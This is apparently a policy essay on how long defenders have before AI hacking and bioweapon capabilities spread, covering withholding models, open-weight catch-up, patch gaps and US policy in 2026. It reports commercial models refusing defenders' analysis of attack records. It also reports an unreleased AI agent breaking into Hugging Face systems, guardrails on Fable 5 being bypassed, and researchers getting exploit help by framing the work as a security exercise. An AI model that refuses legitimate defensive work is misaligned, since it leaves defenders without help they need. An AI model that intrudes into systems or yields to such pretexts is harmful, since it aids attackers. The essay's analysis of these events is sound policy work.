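AI agents could do some of the recruits' work. By October 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI systems could handle some research tasks, such as designing experiments, that had taken teams of experts weeks or months. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that automated laboratories are reducing the need for years of hands-on training, and that research without any human involvement may be possible within a decade.

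In an invented example, 100 people want to carry out an attack that needs a team of five, so they can form at most 20 teams. If each of the four people a leader approaches has a 20 percent chance of exposing the plot, 41 percent of the teams finish recruiting without being exposed, which leaves about eight attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 percent. If AI agents can replace the other four members, all 100 people can try separately, and with the same 1 percent chance each, the chance of at least one success rises to 63 percent.

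This assumes that one person with agents is as likely to succeed as a team of five. That is more plausible for network intrusion, which happens entirely on computers, than for biology, where someone still has to obtain and handle materials. But even if working alone cut each person's chance of success to a tenth of a team's, 100 separate attempts would give about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, slightly more than the eight teams had.

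## How long is the window for preparing, and whom does delay help?

Open-weight models matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview roughly five to seven months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. That gave Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, time to fix hundreds of flaws, but many maintainers of other free software couldn't keep up with the flaws reported to them. Nobody has measured a comparable period for biological weapons. Withholding a model delays attackers who have no other way to get the capability, but it can also leave defenders waiting longer than well-resourced attackers.

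### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between learning what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and the day they can do it an "adaptation buffer". Toner reasons that matching a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so limits on access can delay its spread but rarely prevent it. Toner therefore wants governments and companies to use the delay to prepare. For hacking, they could help operators of critical infrastructure improve security and plan for recovery after a major attack. For biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these measures only as illustrations.

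The buffer can start before the window of control, because people may foresee a capability before any model has it. After that, a developer shows that its model has the capability, a cheap or open-weight model makes it widely available, and attackers eventually use it widely and well. Toner's buffer ends when the capability becomes widely available. Defenders may have longer in practice, since attackers still have to adopt the tool and learn to use it. Let w be the warning before the first model, a the availability lag, u the adoption and effective-use lags together, and d the time defenders need. The time to spare is then:

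w + a + u − d

If the result is negative, effective attacks begin before defenders are ready. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release, which increases a, and by forecasting capabilities better, which increases w. Preparing faster also lengthens the buffer, because it reduces d.

Forecasters can't count on much warning of new capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The trend pointed to a model this capable around November, and by then open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview.

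The table therefore assumes no warning and starts from the first model's announcement. The guesses are rough and based on the evidence about lags, earlier weapons and past software updates.

| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Availability lag | 4–7 months (measured) | 3–12 months (guessed from general ability) |
| Adoption and effective use | 2–12 months (guessed from the fastest known cases) | 1 year to never (guessed) |
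| Total time after the first model | 6–19 months | 15 months or more |
| Time defenders need | 1–18 months (guessed from past updates) | 1–10 years (guessed) |
| Time to spare | From 12 months too late to 18 months early | From almost 9 years too late to no attack at all |

For hacking, differences between defenders account for more of the uncertainty than differences between attackers. A browser company can send an update to most of its users within weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may need more than a year to install one, as some organisations did after EternalBlue.

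The biology column is mostly guesswork, but part of the window for biology has probably closed. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most virologists on written questions in early 2025, and open-weight models have since had time to catch up on that kind of knowledge. Defenders now rely mainly on the difficulty of laboratory work and the small number of people who want to cause an epidemic. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models would soon help novices make known pathogens. The novice laboratory trial later found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. If that warning was early, defenders have more time than Toner feared, but the extra time helps only if they use it to prepare.

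### Whom does a restriction delay?

A developer that withholds a model delays only people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, using three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services, have the means to look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders look for substitutes too, but some, such as small hospitals, have fewer ways to find one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

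In the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of finding a substitute, expressed as a rate per year. The average wait in years is one divided by that rate. Commey's main example uses rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. If someone has several independent ways to get a substitute, the total rate is the sum of the rates for each, so blocking one adds little to the average wait if the others are fast.

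Commey then calculates how much time each group can expect to have with the capability, counting access in later years for less than access now. If λ is the group's rate and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly later access loses value, the result is:

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Discounted access always rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so under a restriction, whichever group finds substitutes faster gets more access.

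This doesn't show that releasing the model would be safer. At the same rates, 61 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Publishing the weights on the first day would give everyone access, so at the end of that year access would be 39 percentage points higher among sophisticated attackers and 50 points higher among defenders. But opportunistic attackers might go from almost no access to full access. So a restriction that barely slows spies could still hold back many ordinary criminals.

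Access can also be more useful to one side than the other. If a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, publishing it can help attackers more than defenders, even when most attackers would soon have found a substitute.

Commey compared four policies: restricted access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few safeguards. Each policy was best under some of the 2,048 sets of assumptions tested. Permanently restricted access was best in 18 percent of them, but this share ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary. These percentages show how sensitive the model is to its assumptions, not how likely each policy is to be right.

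Defenders can end up with less access to AI than an attacker. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Commey, the company's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. OpenAI later said the intruder was mainly one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. We can't tell from one incident how often safeguards obstruct defenders, and nobody has published a count.

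### The chance of a useful head start

Developers can also give selected defenders a model before anyone else. This helps defenders only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly.

In Commey's model, a defender finishes this work at a constant rate m and attackers find a substitute at a constant rate s. The chance that the defender finishes during a very short interval dx, at time x, is m·e^(−mx)·dx. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−sx). If the two are independent, multiplying them gives the chance that the defender finishes at that moment and is ahead of the attackers. Adding up these chances from the start of the window to its end at time t gives:

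∫₀ᵗ m·e^(−(m+s)x) dx = [m / (m + s)] × [1 − e^(−(m+s)t)]

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The other factor lowers that chance to account for the window closing.

Suppose that, on average, a defender needs six months (m = 2) and attackers need about 12.6 months (s = 0.95), and that the window lasts half a year (t = 0.5). The fraction is 2/2.95, or 0.678, and the other factor is 1 − e^(−1.475), or 0.771, so the defender has about a 52 percent chance of a useful head start. If attackers also need six months on average (s = 2), the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.865, or about 43 percent.

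| Defender's average time | Length of window | Chance if s = 0.95 | Chance if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (m = 2) | 6 months | 52% | 43% |
| 6 months (m = 2) | 12 months | 64% | 49% |
| 3 months (m = 4) | 6 months | 74% | 63% |

In these examples, doubling the defender's speed helps more than doubling the length of the window. Even a long window helps little when the defender is much slower than the attackers. In Commey's example, the defender needs two years on average and the attackers need three months. A one-year window then has an 11 percent chance of helping, and an endless one would raise that only to 11.1 percent.

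All these rates are illustrative. Commey says nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, or how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection. The formula also covers only one attacker. If five intelligence services were looking for a substitute independently, each at a rate of 0.95, the chance of beating all of them in half a year would be about 29 percent.

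The assumption of a constant, independent chance is also doubtful, because many attackers and defenders are waiting for the same event. When a company publishes a model's weights, both sides can download them that day. If attackers had no access until then, a defender with m = 2 would have a 57 percent chance of finishing within five months and a 69 percent chance within seven. Once the weights are published, the outcome depends on who learns to use the model faster. Commey tested this by adding a delay between publication and effective use. With the other assumptions unchanged, defenders had to learn to use the model sooner than sophisticated attackers for immediate publication of open weights with safeguards to be better than early access for selected defenders.

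### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview was a large attempt to give defenders a head start. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. It also promised $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations, according to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*.

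| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access | |
| Early June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version with safeguards | 2 months |
| Late August | Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Almost 5 months |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Almost 7 months |

Mozilla used the time to fix security bugs in Firefox. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that 423 security bugs were fixed in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. The model was not the only reason for the increase. Mozilla's *Behind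 the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company had also become much better at directing AI models and filtering out their mistakes.

Other companies also found more flaws. Epoch AI found that the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these companies were also spending far more on the search, so cheaper models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on its code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

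Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* gives the figures as of 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,587 |
| Disclosed to the projects' maintainers | About 530 |
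| Fixed | 75 |

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes quickly enough. If Anthropic disclosed the flaws at a steady pace after the announcement, maintainers were fixing them at a rate of about 2.5 a year, close to the m = 2 in the example. That rate overstates how quickly people were protected, because users still had to install each fix and Anthropic had not yet disclosed about two-thirds of the confirmed flaws.

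Defenders outside the programme had to wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes Fable 5 as having guardrails that make it hard to use for attacks on networks. Days later, Amazon told the White House that someone had bypassed the guardrails, and the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was too complicated to follow, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security leaders called for an end to the controls, arguing that they put defenders at a disadvantage.

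Fixing the flaws that one model can find doesn't protect software from the next model. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in code Mozilla had added since April. But if many were older, a browser well prepared for models like Mythos Preview still had weaknesses that a stronger model could find.

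### When did open-weight models catch up?

GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is arguably the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview. Zhipu announced it on 14 August with a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test that uses known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent in April. By June, however, Epoch AI thought the strongest models were so close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym that the test could barely distinguish them. On ExploitBench, a harder test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models of the time.

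The evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview is stronger. In AISI's simulated networks, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better than Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had at least four and a half months before anyone could download a model that arguably matched Mythos Preview, and at most seven months before anyone could download one that clearly did.

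Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. If those partners had used the time to protect their own systems, each would have had about a 7 percent chance of finishing before attackers had access, according to the formula with m = 2 and s = 0.95. Two weeks may be enough to check a model's safeguards, but it is very little time to repair the software the model can attack.

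Several people had predicted how long open-weight models would take:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until open-weight models catch up | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor | April | About 6 months | October 2026 |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | 13 April | 12–18 months | April–October 2027 |
| Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security | June | 7–10 months | January–April 2027 |

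Stamos's estimate, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, was the closest. Clark gave a longer estimate, a year to a year and a half, at a public event. As Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports his wording, that period might start only after other companies had matched Mythos, which would make the implied date later still.

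Clinton's forecast of seven to ten months appeared in Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) on 24 June, as a warning that organisations had a narrow window to strengthen their systems. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than four and a half months later, so the forecast was at least two and a half months too long if the standard is matching Mythos 5. It could still prove right for a higher standard, such as breaking into a well-secured network. The forecast was close to the lag that AISI had measured for most of 2025, but that lag had shortened by July, so anyone planning around the older figure would have expected more time than they got.

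Three forecasts about one model are too few to show that experts usually overestimate the delay. Still, an organisation that had trusted Anthropic's forecasts and scheduled its improvements for early 2027 would have been unprepared when the weights came out.

### How quickly can defenders install a fix?

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. With open-source software, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 used this period, known as the patch gap, in its attacks on Firefox. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, give the details of the experiments:

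| | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Successful attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October | No successful attack |
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours; fastest success in 12 | |
| Computing cost per successful attack | About $1,000 | |
| Total research spending | More than $100,000 | About $100,000 |

An attacker starting from nothing would have had to pay more than the $1,000 for the final run, because the larger sum also covers early experiments and setting up a realistic test environment. But that cost is spread over every later attack. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and neither Zhipu nor any other company hosting it blocked their requests. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The attacks on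 Chrome failed, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a few days after the study, may succeed.

Firefox and Chrome send out updates every week, which is fast for software. Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship. Mozilla had normally kept detailed bug reports private for several months after an update, because some users are slow to install it.

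Secrecy, though, helps defenders who can pay for early fixes and harms those who can't. Saini observes in *Security and Vendor response* that several companies now collect flaws found by AI, prepare fixes in private and deliver them to paying subscribers or approved members before telling the public. This protects those customers from attackers who study published fixes, but everyone else unknowingly keeps running the faulty software.

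A public update protects only the people who install it. WannaCry spread almost two months after Microsoft released a fix, through computers whose owners hadn't installed it. A company with technical staff on call can update quickly, but a small business whose website nobody maintains may not install a fix for months. An attacker who can build an exploit in two days may therefore have a long time to use it after the update comes out.

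## Which measures would slow the spread, and are they worth their cost?

Restricting access to AI models can probably delay the spread of a dangerous hacking capability by months, but not by years. Screening DNA orders and strengthening computer security hinder attackers whichever model they use. Restrictions are easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people and few legitimate users need the knowledge involved. Defenders against hacking need almost the same skills as attackers, so restrictions on hacking capabilities hinder more legitimate work.

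The table sorts the main measures by what they change for a potential attacker:

| Measure | What it changes | Lag it mainly lengthens | How attackers get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Supply of capable models | Availability | Download a model that someone else trained |
| Security for model weights | Supply | Availability | Wait for an open-weight equivalent |
| Delayed open release | Supply | Availability | Use another developer's model |
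| Identity checks and monitoring | Trialability | Adoption | Switch to an open-weight model |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Complexity | Adoption and effective use | Retrain the model or supply the missing facts |
| Screening of DNA orders | Complementary assets | Effective use | Find a supplier that doesn't screen |
| Better defences | Relative advantage of attacking | Adoption and effective use | Look for a weaker target |

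### Chips, weights and open release

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them. Software built into a chip could also use signal delays to estimate the chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable the chip if it was in the wrong country.

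The computing power used to train a model reportedly has a correlation of more than 95 percent with its test scores. This is good evidence that a developer with few chips will struggle to match the frontier, but weaker evidence that it will struggle to reach a fixed level of capability, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. If costs fall tenfold every two years, cutting a developer's budget by a factor of k delays it by 2 × log₁₀(k) years, so halving the budget would delay it by about seven months. That would roughly double the current lag in hacking, although Chinese developers have caught up faster than this calculation implies.

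Chip controls do much less to stop people from running an existing model than to limit who can train a large one. Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but could more realistically limit who can build a training cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Securing the weights of closed models keeps a theft or leak from suddenly ending the availability lag. Hendrycks and colleagues propose protecting weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the most capable states. They think keeping out the best intelligence services could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Even good security does little to contain a given capability once somebody publishes an equivalent model.

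Delaying open release is the most direct way to lengthen the availability lag, but it works only if nobody else publishes a similar model first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. If a written test set the threshold, the ban might already be too late, because open-weight models have had time to match OpenAI's o3 on virology questions. A threshold based on how well a model helps novices finish laboratory work would be more useful, but slower and more expensive to test.

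Companies can also make their models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded in October to what it called industrial-scale distillation of Claude. The company stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. This could slow followers who depend on distillation, but those with enough chips and skill could still train a model another way.

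### Safeguards and missing knowledge

Identity checks and monitoring make it harder to try out a closed model for a crime. Some attackers still get through, as the spies who used Claude Code did, and others can go elsewhere, as many criminals using ARTEX did by choosing cheap Chinese models. Monitoring therefore helps mainly by confining many attackers to models several months behind the frontier.

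Safeguards on an open-weight model are weaker still. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams can remove them cheaply and that some developers choose not to include them. The French company Mistral published some weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data makes it harder to recover later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with about seven billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, and the filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the information if someone supplied it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has over 400 times as many weights, so the result may not hold for the models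 that matter most.

Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing virology data also makes a model less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease. Removing hacking data would probably make a model even less useful, because much of what an intruder needs to know is also needed to repair code.

### DNA orders and stronger defences

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers, which could leave an attacker with a good plan but no way to carry it out. But screening has often failed in practice. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so voluntary screening by most of the industry gives limited protection.

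Experts still expect strong screening to help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, they predicted that compulsory screening and strong AI safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk they expected from AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The survey didn't separate the effects of the two measures, and the predictions are opinions about a situation nobody has seen.

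Better defences instead make attacks less rewarding. Bernardi and colleagues divide them into ways to avoid an attack, defend against it and remedy the damage, using targeted phishing as an example. Whichever model the attacker uses, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, limit the number of people who can open sensitive files, and plant false documents so that a buyer of stolen ones can't trust them.

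Defences can make a large difference, as GLM-5.3's failure against Chrome showed. But attackers can switch to easier targets, so one company's better defences may shift attacks to a hospital or school.

### US policy in 2026

American policy combines voluntary testing of models with compulsory licences for chips. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, directs the NSA to use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they share the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry wanted 14 days.

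The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are the defenders most likely to fall behind, and the order directs agencies to help them get security tools, including the covered models where appropriate.

Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three unnamed people familiar with the plan. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the US government might review such models later if their abilities improved sharply. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had finished the framework in August but not published it. For now the exemption probably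 does little to speed up proliferation, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and a voluntary American scheme wouldn't cover them.

The government has intervened more with closed models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) describes officials choosing which organisations could use new models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The ban on foreign nationals using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came ten days after the executive order. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the ban was an export-licence requirement that applied even inside the United States.

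Anthropic could comply by withdrawing both models because it ran them itself. Khawam points out that a developer loses this control when it publishes the weights, so export controls have to apply before then. The strictest American restriction of the year therefore applied to models whose developer could already monitor users and close their accounts.

The White House and the leading AI companies reached an accord on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its trade blacklist over distillation, and describes a policy of procurement bans and support for American competitors. A procurement ban can keep a Chinese model out of government offices, but it doesn't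 stop criminals from downloading it.

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

Chip policy became stricter in November. Companies barred from buying American chips could rent them in another country's data centres, and a new rule aims to stop this, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips because President Trump had ordered a change of terminology, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, gives more detail:

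| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers | Data centres and chip sellers must look for direct or indirect owners in countries under US arms embargoes, including China |
| New licences | Sellers need one to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| Time to comply | Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the new licences |

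The rule officially targets the training of advanced models by companies based in countries of concern. If it works, it should lengthen the availability lag by slowing the Chinese developers who publish the best open-weight models. It won't affect models they have already released.

### The case for keeping dangerous models from rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can do, because the threat of retaliation may restrain a government but won't restrain a group that welcomes destruction. They think publicly releasing a model that can help make biological weapons could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because a release makes the model available to everyone and can't be reversed.

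They also think rivals could cooperate. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-interest, and later paid to secure dangerous materials in Russia. China has as much reason as anyone to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The argument is strongest for contagious diseases, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and vaccines or new protective systems may take years to prepare.

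### The case for a short delay and rapid adaptation

Toner agrees that terrorists might misuse AI but doubts that governments can keep a given capability scarce for long. She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

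A rule based on a fixed level of model ability would also cover more and smaller developers every year, and perhaps eventually private individuals, according to Bernardi and colleagues. In 2020, only one company had been able to build GPT-3. Four years later, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to do more to reduce the harm that a widely available model can cause, which would also make it safer to publish useful models.

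Neither proposal guarantees safety. Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if several threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open release by a year or two to give defenders time, so they disagree with her much less than their language suggests.

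### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear controls were enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and its core methods are widely known. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. One discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a country that had relied on them would be unprepared.

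Kapoor and Narayanan favor making society better at withstanding attacks. When worms began spreading across the internet, software companies responded with automated testing, faster updates and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting computers. Automated tools can find flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been free for years, and defenders have come to depend on them. In biology, they recommend screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials more closely, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

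They don't oppose every restriction. They call chip controls modest and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. They also acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow organisational changes that delay ordinary businesses. Their case is weakest on politics, because resilience requires many agencies and companies to act, and they describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming.

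### The case for wide access

Saxe writes only about hacking, and argues that restricting AI models in that field makes people less safe. There are far more defenders than attackers, and defenders have more computing power and can check software with AI before releasing it. Attackers already have open-weight models, which they can retrain to be more useful for crime than a closed model with safeguards. On this view, withholding a closed model mostly hurts defenders. Saxe would offer the best closed models widely and rely on monitoring to catch abuse.

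Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, much of the democratic world could end up running its servers with Chinese models that it can't fully inspect. Saxe thinks this danger outweighs the extra help that stronger American models would give attackers, but doesn't estimate either.

Events since then have made at least one supporter of open models less confident. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written in early autumn that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed a month after its release. October then brought a rush of critical flaws in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab, and people called it "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his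 argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expects the software industry to have to make expensive changes to how it works, and thinks "fine" may have understated that.

Events in October 2026 are ambiguous evidence about the risks of open-weight models. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that security researchers had found the PHP flaws with OpenAI and Google models, so open-weight models may have played no part. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported that attackers had not exploited those flaws on a large scale by 26 October. But British and American agencies were reporting more AI-driven break-ins that autumn, many of which involved open-weight models.

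### What the disagreement depends on

The evidence on how fast costs fall favours Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan. Open-weight models catch up with the leading models within months, and models small enough for consumer hardware do so not long afterwards, so a permanent restriction on a software-only capability would soon have to cover ordinary computers.

Saxe is right that some defenders adopt faster than attackers. Mozilla quickly used Mythos Preview, and one browser update protects millions of people. But many open-source maintainers fell behind, while criminals took up ARTEX soon after its release. Having more defenders than attackers helps little when each defender must install the fix separately, because an intruder can target the slowest. Wide access therefore helps most where a few skilled teams can protect everyone else.

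The severity of the worst possible outcome explains much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and colleagues, who worry most about engineered diseases, and Saxe, who discusses only hacking. In Righetti's model, a future system that helps many more people make a virus adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Delaying that system by six months would save about 6,000 lives on average, although the true figure could be several times lower or more than ten times higher. The burden of restricting detailed virology help to verified scientists looks small by comparison.

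The same calculation makes a weaker case for delaying hacking capabilities. If a new capability led to one extra attack as costly as NotPetya every ten years, a six-month delay would save about $500 million on average, which could easily be less than the cost of keeping a leading programming model from its customers. The risk of an attack that shuts down a power grid could still justify the delay, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how likely such an attack is.

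Limiting open release requires countries to coordinate, because one developer that publishes a model can undo everyone else's restraint. If five developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of honouring an agreement, the chance that all five would honour it is only 33 percent. American restrictions alone would hardly change the availability lag while Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Saxe expects cooperation between the American and Chinese governments to fail because they have not managed it on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

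Arms control is a more encouraging precedent, but it relied partly on materials that inspectors could measure, and studies disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. Zhipu and Moonshot each waited about two weeks before publishing their latest weights, so Chinese developers will accept some delay without a treaty. They would give up more by agreeing to leave dangerous virology out of open-weight models, but much less than they would under a ban on publishing models that are good at programming, the kind most of their customers want.
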